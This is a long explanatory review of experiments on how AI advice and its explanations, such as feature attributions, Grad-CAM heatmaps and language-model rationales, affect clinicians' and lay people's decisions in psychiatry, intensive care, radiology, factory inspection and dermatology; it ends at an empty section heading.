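Psychiatrists often find a suitable antidepressant by trial and error, and about a third of patients have not recovered after trying up to four. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) tested whether advice from a model would improve the choice in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. They recruited 220 American clinicians, nearly nine in ten of them psychiatrists, and asked each to make 17 choices about five invented patients. Each description included a drug that had already failed, a good reason to avoid certain drugs and an irrelevant reason.

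The clinicians made five of the choices unaided. For the other twelve, they saw a ranked list of five drugs, with the predicted chance that the patient would stay on each drug for at least three months. The researchers wrote these lists themselves, without using a model, so that the top drug was a good choice in eight cases and a bad one in four, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease from high blood pressure. The rest of the list was always reasonable. The researchers told the clinicians that each recommendation came from a different machine-learning model, so that nobody could learn how often the advice was right.

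To score the clinicians' choices, five academic specialists in psychiatric drugs, with an average of 26 years in practice, rated 24 antidepressants for each patient. They gave a drug 1 if it was among the best choices, 0.5 if it was fair and 0 if it was among the worst. A clinician's score for choosing a drug was the most common of its five ratings.

Some recommendations had no explanation. Others had a placebo explanation, "recommendations are based on patients' ICD-9 codes", which refers to the standard codes for diagnoses and gives no information about the particular patient. The placebo is needed to tell whether clinicians follow explained advice more often because the reasons convince them or because the presence of any reason reassures them. A third version was a feature attribution that named four facts from the patient's history as the basis for the recommendation. The fourth gave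 prescribing heuristics, rules of thumb that two specialists had written, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. A doctor can check the recommended drug against these rules, although they don't describe a model's calculation.

### Small gains from right advice

The clinicians scored 0.357 on average without advice, 0.384 with right advice and 0.299 with wrong advice. The loss from wrong advice was statistically significant, but the gain from right advice was not. Right recommendations outnumbered wrong ones two to one, so the effects cancelled out and the average with advice was 0.356.

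Choosing the top drug on every list would have scored 0.667. Jacobs and colleagues emphasise the harm from wrong advice, but these clinicians lost far more points by ignoring right advice. When the advice was right, following it would have scored 1 each time, but they averaged 0.384. They couldn't have known it was right two times in three, so ignoring it wasn't foolish. The scoring may also have been too strict. A low score means disagreement with five specialists, all working in the northeastern United States, and not necessarily harm to a patient.

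The average scores for each type of explanation were:

| Explanation | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature attribution | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing heuristics | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The study's best-known result about explanations is its lowest score, 0.262, for clinicians given wrong advice with a feature-attribution explanation. This is significantly below the unaided score of 0.357, and Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations can make overreliance worse. But that comparison measures the combined effect of the wrong advice and the explanation. The score for wrong advice without an explanation was 0.298, and adding the explanation lowered it by 0.036, which was not significant. The margin of error on that difference is about 0.07 in either direction, based on the published confidence intervals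 and ignoring the fact that the same people gave both sets of answers. The explanation may therefore have lowered scores substantially, had no effect, or raised them slightly.

The difference between the feature attribution and the placebo is 0.049, also within the margin of error, so the study doesn't show that the content of the feature attribution mattered. There is also no sign that a placebo makes people accept advice more readily. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that feature attributions did worst because they contain less information than heuristics. But the placebo contains even less, and clinicians who saw it with wrong advice scored higher than those who saw the feature attribution. With differences this small, the order of the four rows may not mean anything.

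None of the explanations in the study clearly protected clinicians from a wrong recommendation. The heuristics had the best chance of doing so because they concern the drug and the patient directly, and their score of 0.327 is the highest in the column. A larger study might confirm that advantage. This one had only about 220 answers for each type of explanation with wrong advice, one from each clinician.

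### Clinicians who knew about machine learning

Clinicians who described themselves as "not at all familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who were "extremely familiar". Clinicians who know how these models fail may be more sceptical of them, but those with more familiarity had lower accuracy scores. They were also more confident in their choices and rated the recommendations as more useful, even though they followed them less often.

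Careless answers could also produce this strange combination of low agreement with the recommendation and high ratings. Someone who picks one of 24 antidepressants at random will match the recommendation about 4% of the time, and someone who clicks the top of every scale will appear familiar with machine learning, confident and impressed by the advice. Jacobs and colleagues recruited through social media over two days in 2019 and paid each participant $20. A fifth of the sample claimed extreme familiarity with machine learning, which seems like a lot for practising psychiatrists at the time. Carelessness is only a guess, but the familiarity result needs to be replicated before anyone designs training around it.

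### Doses for patients with sepsis

Doctors choose an antidepressant from a list, but in intensive care they also decide how much of a treatment to give. There may be no agreed answer to score these decisions against, whereas there often is one for a diagnosis from an X-ray. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is the usual example. When a patient's blood pressure falls, doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Too much or too little of either can be fatal, and specialists disagree about the right balance.

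The best-known model for this problem, the AI Clinician, learned from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients. It uses more than forty measurements to sort each patient into one of 750 groups. It then recommends the combination of doses that, based on earlier patients' outcomes, should lead to the fewest deaths in that group.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors set hourly doses for patients from old hospital records. For some patients, the doctors saw only the record. For others, they also saw the doses earlier doctors had given in similar cases, the doses recommended by the AI Clinician, or those recommendations with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient in different conditions, so the researchers could measure how much each kind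 of information changed the prescriptions.

Fluid doses differed from unaided doses by an average of 90 ml an hour when doctors saw the AI's recommendation, and by 85 ml an hour when they also saw an explanation. Vasopressor doses differed by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute in both conditions, so the explanation had no measurable additional effect. These averages count increases and decreases alike as positive differences, so ordinary disagreement between doctors inflates them. Seeing earlier doctors' doses produced an average difference of 70 ml an hour in fluids, which Nagendran and colleagues could not distinguish from no effect. The AI's real influence on fluid doses is therefore probably well below 90 ml an hour.

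The explanation was also weak. It listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group average. This helps explain why the model put the patient in that group, but not why patients like this should get more fluid, which is what a doctor wants to know. Some participants commented that the listed measurements made no physiological sense. A better explanation might have had more influence, but the experiment had no correct answers to compare decisions against, so it couldn't have shown whether that influence improved them.

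Afterwards, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5. Those who gave higher ratings didn't follow the explained recommendations more closely. Helpfulness ratings also predicted behaviour poorly in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. The doctors' general attitudes to AI didn't predict their behaviour either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports the same for an experiment in which an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses, whatever they thought of AI in general or of this system's reliability.

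### Taking part of the advice

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while choosing treatments for four patients from hospital records. They used their own retrained version of the AI Clinician and picked moments when its recommendation differed from what most doctors had done. The clinicians treated the first patient unaided. For the second they saw the recommendation in words, and for the third they also saw a feature attribution. For the fourth they saw a chart of five possible treatments, with the model's score for each and how often earlier doctors had chosen it.

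The clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the feature attribution than without it, and said it increased their confidence more. But their decisions hardly changed: they chose to raise, lower or leave both treatments exactly as the AI recommended about 42% of the time, regardless of what information came with the recommendation. Clinicians who saw no recommendation made the same choice as the AI 33% of the time, so most of the apparent acceptance was agreement that would have occurred without the AI. The clinicians saw the versions in a fixed order, so growing familiarity with the tool could explain some of the higher ratings.

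The recordings showed why the agreement rate was so flat. Seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout. Three either followed it completely or dismissed it, mostly depending on how sure they already were, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation. The largest group, twelve people, accepted some parts of a recommendation and rejected or postponed others, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. One clinician agreed with the AI about giving fluids and was glad to use its recommended amount because that left one fewer decision to make. Another accepted a small dose of vasopressor in principle but wanted to give fluids first and wait a couple of hours. A third first followed the advice to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluids and added some.

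The researchers judged that the AI had no influence on 45 of the 72 decisions clinicians made with it, and that clinicians followed its advice completely in 12 and partially in 15. A measure that records only acceptance or rejection would misrepresent the 15 partial cases. It would either miss the AI's effect on those treatments or imply that clinicians chose exactly what the AI recommended.

When doctors follow only part of a recommendation, such systems are harder to test on real patients. The AI Clinician's estimates apply to a combination of doses, and nobody has estimated what happens when a doctor takes the vasopressor dose from the model's plan and the fluids from her own. If those patients do badly, the trial can't show whether the model, the doctor or the mixture was at fault. Sivaraman and colleagues also found a hint of such mixtures in their quantitative results, though the sample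 is too small to rule out chance. With AI advice, clinicians made 36 decisions that differed from what most senior doctors had chosen unaided, but only six of these fully matched the AI's recommendation.

Explanations affected some of the negotiations. One clinician wanted to restart a vasopressor but gave fluids instead after seeing from the chart that few others had restarted one. That decision may have been wise, but it was based on other doctors' habits, and several colleagues worried that the chart would steer novices towards common mistakes. Another clinician rejected a recommendation because the feature attribution listed a low level of urea nitrogen in the blood as a factor, and the clinician couldn't see why that would favour fluids over vasopressors. As in the dosing experiment, the attribution only explained how the model had grouped the patient, so it couldn't explain the choice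 of treatment.

### Rejecting a dose but moving towards it

Researchers can record partial acceptance by asking for a dose before and after the advice. A common measure of influence is

(final dose − initial dose) / (advised dose − initial dose)

which is 0 for a doctor who doesn't move and 1 for one who adopts the advice completely. Suppose that a doctor plans to give 100 ml of fluid an hour, the AI recommends 300 and she settles on 150. Her score is 0.25, although she would probably say that she had rejected the recommendation.

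Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, used this measure alongside a yes-or-no question. They put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients and set doses before and after seeing advice written by the researchers. For two patients, the advice was unsafe, recommending far too much or far too little of a drug. The yes-or-no question was whether the doctors would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

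The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They told safe from unsafe much better than participants in the antidepressant study did, though the unsafe doses were extreme and the doctors had already committed to their own doses. They would have stopped about 44 safe recommendations and let through about 13 unsafe ones. Some of those 13 might have been caught in practice, because the doctor asked for a senior colleague's opinion.

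The doses look less reassuring, because vasopressor doses moved by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and only 0.01 after safe advice. The influence score did not differ significantly between the two, but moving the same fraction of the way towards an extreme dose is a bigger change. Fluid doses moved less after unsafe advice (40 ml an hour) than after safe advice (80 ml an hour). The doctors most affected by unsafe advice also tended to ask for help. Still, recording only whether doctors would stop the AI would have missed its effect on what they prescribed.

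People may accept much more bad advice when they can only accept or reject it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 68 people from a paid online panel, 59 of them nurses, saw 21 written patient cases, each with a diagnosis and a recommendation. They accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones, although they trusted the wrong ones less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. The two studies differ in so many ways that it's unclear whether the response format caused the difference. For example, the panel members didn't have to commit to a diagnosis first, and nobody independently verified their qualifications. Choudhury and colleagues also counted 50 missing answers as rejections, which makes the panel look slightly more sceptical than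 it was.

### Whether doctors look at the explanation

The doctors in the simulated ward saw four explanations at once: the most important measurements, the most influential past patients, the predicted change in the risk of death, and how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives. If doctors use explanations to investigate suspicious advice, they should look at them more when the advice is unsafe. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, using the 19 doctors whose eye movements they could record. On average, the doctors' eyes rested on the AI's screen 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, mostly because they looked more at the recommendation itself. Their eyes rested on the explanations an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75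 times when it was safe.

Both papers from the simulation present this as evidence that doctors didn't turn to the explanations for help, but the data can't exclude a moderate increase in attention. 94 is a quarter more than 75, and the eye-tracking paper says the sample was too small to detect such a difference reliably. The data also can't show how the explanations affected decisions, because every doctor saw all four explanations with every recommendation.

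A more recent study of antibiotics gives clearer evidence that doctors leave explanations unread. In *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing*, published in November 2025, 42 prescribers from 23 British hospitals decided whether patients on intravenous antibiotics could switch to tablets. An AI gave advice on some of the twelve written cases. Its explanations were optional, and the prescribers consulted them only 9% of the time. They could still recognise and ignore incorrect advice, and where the AI clearly affected their decisions, it made them less likely to switch patients to tablets. They also rated the software's usability as good, so a confusing design is probably not the main reason they skipped the explanations.

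Doctors who already know what to do have little reason to read why a model agrees with them, and those who disagree may find it quicker to examine the patient. In the sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues, 11 of the 24 clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or raising the patient's legs to see whether more fluid would help. The AI had no access to those tests, so explaining its reasoning could not replace them. Explanations that refer to outside evidence may be more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians were more likely to adopt a language model's answer when it had a supporting citation, whether the answer was right or wrong.

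Several of the sepsis clinicians said their trust would depend mainly on evidence they had read before using the tool, and the most common suggestion was a randomised trial showing that patients did better with it. The doctors in the 2023 dosing experiment also rated trial evidence as more important than observational evidence, although only slightly (3.3 versus 3.0 on a five-point scale). Doctors can learn from a trial how much to trust a model on average, but the sepsis clinicians said they would still use their own judgement in individual cases.

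## Heatmaps for X-rays and factory inspection

The explanations in the sepsis experiments listed measurements whose relevance some doctors couldn't see. An explanation of an X-ray diagnosis can point to a place in the image for the doctor to check immediately, which ought to make bad advice easier to catch. In one experiment, factory workers who had heatmaps overruled nearly all of an AI's mistakes, but in another, well-known experiment, heatmaps did little for hospital clinicians advised by a biased model.

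### How a heatmap is computed

LIME finds the important parts of an image by greying out patches thousands of times. Many medical heatmaps come from a quicker method, gradient-weighted class activation mapping, which *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced. The method works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through many layers of pattern detectors. Each detector in the last of these layers produces a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly its pattern is present in each part of the image. The network uses these grids to compute a score for each possible finding, such as a lung lesion.

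To explain the lesion score, the method first works out how much the score would rise if a detector's response rose slightly. This is the gradient, and its average over the grid becomes the detector's weight. The method then multiplies each grid by its detector's weight and adds the grids together, cell by cell. Finally, it sets any negative totals to zero, stretches the result to the size of the X-ray and colours it in. In symbols,

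heat in a cell = max(0, Σ w · A)

where A is a detector's response in that cell, w is the detector's weight, and the sum runs over all the detectors.

As an invented example, take a network with two detectors and a grid of four cells:

| | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale round patches (weight 0.5) | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Straight edges (weight −0.2) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
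| Weighted total | −1 | 3.8 | −1 | 1 |
| Heatmap | 0 | 3.8 | 0 | 1 |

The heatmap would be bright in the upper right and faint in the lower right. A radiologist could see which region raised the lesion score most, but not that a pale round patch was responsible, because the addition combines the detectors' outputs. She also couldn't tell whether the network had responded to a tumour or to a harmless shadow in the same place. The heatmap also omits the evidence on the left that counted against a lesion. The grid is coarse, typically seven cells by seven, so each cell covers about five centimetres of an adult's chest, which is wider than most small lesions.

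Networks commonly average each detector's grid before computing the score. In those that do, the weighted totals add up to the score, apart from a constant. Here they add up to 2.8. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, conclude that such a map only rearranges the score and can't be independent evidence for it. The highlighted location is still new information for someone who has seen only the score, but the heatmap's brightness is no reason to believe the diagnosis, since a confident mistake also produces a bright heatmap.

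### A biased model with a visible flaw

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a faulty model. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (long-term damage to the airways and lungs) was a cause.

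Clinicians assessed the first two cases without AI, as a baseline. The next six came with a model's predictions, and a random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. Three of the six used a standard model and three used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high chance of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* includes a heatmap for this model that highlights the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, where low bone density is a sign of age, but not the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the team had considered these flaws obvious and expected clinicians to notice them.

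Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Most of the 4.4-point gain came from the prediction. The heatmaps added only about 1.5 points, which is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure. With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but this could also have been chance, since the interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better.

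Jabbour and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the heatmaps did not mitigate the harm. The data exclude anything close to full protection, but they don't exclude a recovery of 7.2 points, which would have undone nearly two-thirds of the loss. Clinicians who could see that the model relied on bones were still much less accurate than they had been with no AI. According to The Hospitalist, the loss without heatmaps came mainly from lower specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed illnesses the patients didn't have, and the heatmaps did little to improve this.

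### Why clinicians didn't act on the flaw

Clinicians may have misread the heatmaps. In the University of Michigan account, Jabbour says that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it conveys. A clinician might see coloured bones and not realise that the model was estimating the patient's age. Or she might realise it and not object, since old age does make pneumonia more likely. A heatmap cannot show that the model was wrongly using age instead of any evidence of infection.

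Two-thirds of the clinicians were also unaware that a model could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. People who don't know that a model can be right for bad reasons have no particular cause to inspect its reasons. But telling them might not have been enough. In Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed experiment, a warning did not lower the median rating that people with heatmaps gave the faulty model.

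Alternatively, the clinicians may not have made the effort to check the heatmaps, since checking takes time and this was an online survey with no real patient. An editorial published with the experiment and quoted by AuntMinnie predicts that time pressure in hospitals would make such errors worse. Doctors may skip explanations anyway, as the antibiotic prescribers usually did.

Some clinicians may also have noticed the flaw and been influenced anyway. To avoid this, they would have had to judge the patient as if they had never seen the estimate that pneumonia was likely. Unsafe advice seems to have similarly influenced the doctors in the simulated intensive-care ward.

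The experiment varied only the model and whether clinicians saw a heatmap, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could help separate them by asking some clinicians, before each diagnosis, whether the heatmap looked reasonable. If clinicians called the bone heatmaps unreasonable but still followed the advice, misreading would not be the main problem.

### Factory workers and radiologists

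*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports a much better result. In two experiments, a random half of the participants saw only an AI's score, and the other half saw the same score with a heatmap. In both experiments, a score below 90 out of 100 meant that the AI suspected a fault or a lesion. The researchers told participants that the AI could make mistakes but not how accurate it was.

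In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland had 35 minutes to inspect pictures of 200 circuit boards, of which 28 had defects such as a missing component. Everyone could see a picture of a faultless board. The heatmaps marked places where the inspected board deviated from a faultless one. In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had at least one.

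The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faulty and faultless images. It keeps people from scoring well by approving everything when faults are rare. Heatmaps raised it from 88.6% to 96.3% in the factory, a gain of 7.7 points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0), and from 79.1% to 83.8% among the radiologists, a gain of 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3). Workers took about five seconds per board and radiologists about ten seconds per X-ray, with or without heatmaps.

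These averages hide a large difference in how the two groups treated wrong advice:

| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers: right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Factory workers: wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists: right advice followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists: wrong advice overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Factory workers with heatmaps followed right advice and overruled wrong advice more often, and 73% of them did better than the AI alone. Radiologists with heatmaps also followed right advice more often, but they overruled wrong advice slightly less often, although Senoner and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The radiologists found as many lesions with heatmaps as without (90.4%), so they improved only by raising fewer false alarms. On the 43 clear X-rays, the average radiologist reported a lesion about fourteen times without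 heatmaps and ten times with them.

The figures for wrong advice also come from very few images. The AI's published success rates imply that it was wrong about five boards out of 200 and five X-rays out of 50. Workers therefore caught an average of about 4.8 of the five errors with heatmaps and 4.3 without, while radiologists caught about 2.5 with heatmaps and 2.9 without. The factory difference was statistically significant across workers, but a different five boards might have given a different result. The fall among radiologists may be noise, but it isn't evidence that heatmaps help them catch errors.

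So the results for the radiologists and the hospital clinicians are more alike than the overall gains suggest. In both experiments, decisions were somewhat better with heatmaps when the advice was right, but there was no clear benefit when it was wrong. The factory result still differs more from the two medical results.

Reviews of medical AI have found similarly mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* includes 13 experiments on performance. Explanations improved results in five, made no difference in six and made them worse in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one of the more rigorous experiments, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% unaided to 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but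 that further gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Convincing explanations of wrong diagnoses

The biased model's heatmaps were meant to look wrong. A wrong diagnosis with an explanation that looks right is a more difficult case. In 2022, a team of American computer scientists and radiologists gave 220 physicians eight chest X-rays with advice from a fictitious AI. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. 132 of the physicians were radiologists, and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. For each X-ray, some saw a local explanation, a box around the region that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw a global explanation, which is meant to convey how a tool works in general. In this study, it was a typical X-ray of the suggested condition, which the AI had supposedly found similar to the patient's.

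When the advice was right, physicians shown boxes reached the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those shown typical X-rays. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. Physicians shown boxes also agreed with the AI after less thought, whether it was right or wrong, although they did not rate its advice as clearly more useful. The researchers call this quick agreement "simple trust". It could explain why boxes improved results when the advice was right but did not protect physicians when it was wrong.

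Experts had drawn the boxes by hand, and every group saw an explanation with the advice. The experiment therefore can't show whether boxes were better than a diagnosis alone or typical X-rays were worse than one. When the advice was correct, boxes helped radiologists only if the AI reported low confidence, and helped the other physicians only if it reported high confidence. These results don't support the idea that specialists always benefit more from a local explanation.

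Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, measured the effect of a heatmap separately from that of the AI's diagnosis. They asked 94 student and qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays, to look for fractures and other problems in X-rays of arms and hands. The participants gave an answer, saw a heatmap, answered again, and then saw the AI's diagnosis. The AI was correct on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

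When the AI was right, participants' accuracy was 49.2% both before and after they saw the heatmap, then rose to 62.6% when they learned the AI's diagnosis. This would be expected if a heatmap shows where a network found its evidence but not how that evidence led to its diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 62.3% to 58.8% after the heatmap and to 57.5% after the diagnosis, though these falls were not statistically significant. Accuracy did fall significantly after the heatmap in cases with a fracture or other problem, and the colours may have drawn attention away from the problem.

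These results call for some caution because more than two-fifths of the participants used a phone and each saw only three examinations. Participants also judged single images before and after seeing the heatmap, but the whole examination once they had the diagnosis. A fracture that is invisible from one angle may be obvious from another, so the diagnosis probably didn't cause all of the rise to 62.6%. The finding that heatmaps alone didn't help is more reliable because it compares answers about the same images.

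In Wagner and Schlippe (2026), *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, 33 physicians and medical students tried eight kinds of explanation and rated heatmaps the hardest to understand, at 2.7 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for a diagnosis with no explanation and 4.2 for a box with a written report. Heatmaps also led to the most false diagnoses, but each kind of explanation came with only one right and one wrong diagnosis, so a difficult X-ray could have produced that ranking. Even with the popular combination of box and report, 32% of the participants' diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false.

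A study by Chapagai and colleagues bears on how often a real model's mistakes would come with a heatmap that looks wrong. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at a second American hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. In one set of images, the heatmap's brightest point fell on the finding 57.5% of the time for the network that was better at locating disease, while radiologists located the finding 88.8% of the time. The researchers then measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest. If the chest fills 60% of an image and contains 90% of the heat, the value is 1.5, while heat spread evenly over the image gives 1.

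Fewer than 3% of the findings that network reported had a value below 1, although about half or more of all its findings were false. So errors as conspicuous as heat outside the chest were rare. At the hospital where the network was trained, keeping only the half of its findings with the most concentrated heatmaps would have slightly raised the share that were false, from 63.6% to 64.8%. In Hanoi, the same rule would have lowered that share from 56.6% to 50.3%. Keeping the half in which the network was most confident instead would have lowered it to 42.1%.

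This measure is much cruder than a radiologist's judgement. It records only whether the heat lies on the chest, not whether it lies on anything suspicious. Since ribs and vertebrae are part of the chest, it might also have missed the bias towards old age. Someone looking at the coloured spot could still recognise a harmless shadow, but a hospital can't assume that wrong diagnoses will have heatmaps in the wrong place.

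### Why the factory was different

The most plausible explanation is that a worker can check a circuit board just by looking at it, so a heatmap that shows where to look makes the recommendation easier to verify. If the AI reports a fault because of a speck of dust, the heatmap leads the worker to the dust, and the worker can see from the reference picture that no component is missing. A radiologist who looks at a coloured spot on a lung still has to decide whether it is a lesion, which is the hard part. And when the question is whether a patient's breathing failed because of pneumonia or heart failure, the answer also depends on symptoms and blood tests that the X-ray doesn't show.

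Users' expertise explains less than one might expect about whether heatmaps help. Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had no experience with the products. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as the workers'. Radiologists, specialists at their own task, did not get better at catching errors. However, most research on biased heatmaps doesn't show how radiologists would judge them, because the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment were hospital generalists. A radiologist might find a heatmap that highlights vertebrae much stranger than they did.

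The two AIs also made different kinds of errors. The factory AI occasionally misjudged a particular board, and a worker could correct the mistake without thinking about the AI. The model that diagnosed pneumonia from age had a faulty rule, so to benefit from its heatmap, clinicians had to recognize that the rule was faulty and then discount the model's prediction. Interviews in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* suggest a similar division. Radiologists in that study used AI to judge how far cancers had spread, and one type of explanation let them check individual lesions but not how the AI classified the cancer.

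The verification account fits these results, but it hasn't been tested against other explanations, because none of the experiments varied the task, the user and the kind of error separately. The AI was wrong about 2.5% of the boards and 10% of the radiologists' X-rays, whereas half of the AI predictions in the hospital experiment came from a biased model. Senoner and colleagues suggest that seeing biased explanations lowered clinicians' trust, which would explain why heatmaps added so little to the standard model. But lower trust should also have made clinicians resist the biased predictions, and those predictions still reduced their accuracy by 9.1 points.

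The heatmaps also differed, since those in the factory compared each board with a faultless one. A heatmap that compared a patient's X-ray with a healthy chest might help radiologists more than one built from a network's gradients. Researchers could test the verification account directly by giving factory workers an AI that relied on something irrelevant, such as the colour of a board's label. If the workers overruled it as easily as they overruled the five scattered mistakes, the difference would lie in the task, but if they followed it, the kind of error would matter more.

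## Written medical reasons for patients, students and physicians

A heatmap can show a patient which part of a mole affected the diagnosis, but she has to work out what is wrong with that part. A written reason, such as "the border is irregular," is easier to understand, and she can check it by looking at the mole. Whether this helps her catch a wrong diagnosis depends on whether she knows how irregular a harmless mole's border can be.

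### Four displays for one skin diagnosis

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested written rationales on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The preprint appeared in December 2025, and Nature Medicine published the final article in August 2026.

The lay people read a short guide to the warning signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They looked at twelve photos and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The researchers had trained a classifier for this task and chose each participant's photos so that it classified ten correctly and two incorrectly.

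Some participants saw only the classifier's diagnosis and confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, made with the gradient method used for X-rays. A third group saw three similar photos from the training data, all with the diagnosis the classifier had given. The rest read a few bullet points by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can interpret images.

The classifier made the diagnosis. GPT-4V received the photo and the classifier's answer, with instructions to explain the reason for that answer and list only criteria it was certain of. It had no information about how the classifier worked, so its explanation could match the classifier's actual basis only by chance. When the classifier was wrong, GPT-4V had to justify a false diagnosis. A system that let GPT-4V contradict the classifier might have had quite different effects.

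Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's output. Half were to decide alone, see the output and then decide again. The other half saw the output immediately and made their second decision after it had disappeared from the screen.

### What rationales did to lay people's answers

Lay people were right about 69.7% of the photos without AI and 75.8% with it. The table shows how much their accuracy changed with each display, in percentage points:

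| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photos | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The main figures did not change on publication. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same 13.4, 21.1 and 14.6 from the Nature Medicine article. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, rounds the first two to 13% and 21%.

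There were only two possible answers, so if people became less accurate on photos that the AI got wrong, they had moved to its wrong answer. Compared with the bare diagnosis, the rationale moved people towards the AI's answer by a further 4.8 points when the AI was right and 6.5 points when it was wrong. Either difference alone could be due to chance, but their sum of 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 21.6) is harder to attribute to chance. So the accuracy of people who read a rationale probably depended more on whether the AI was right.

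Someone who is right 70% of the time can gain at most 30 percentage points but lose up to 70, so the larger losses in the table don't mean that people found wrong advice more convincing.

In one of the preprint's examples, the classifier mistook an abnormal but benign mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A patient who looked at the photo might well have agreed, but a lopsided shape doesn't prove that a mole is a melanoma, because some harmless moles are lopsided too. Xu and colleagues found that the rationales rarely described signs that were absent, but often cited signs that were faint or only partly present.

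Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, low-quality rationales raised lay people's accuracy by about 11 points more than low-quality heatmaps, and by about 9 points more than low-quality sets of similar photos. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The preprint's comparisons support only the narrower claim that low-quality rationales are more persuasive than low-quality heatmaps or sets of photos.

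### How accurate the AI has to be

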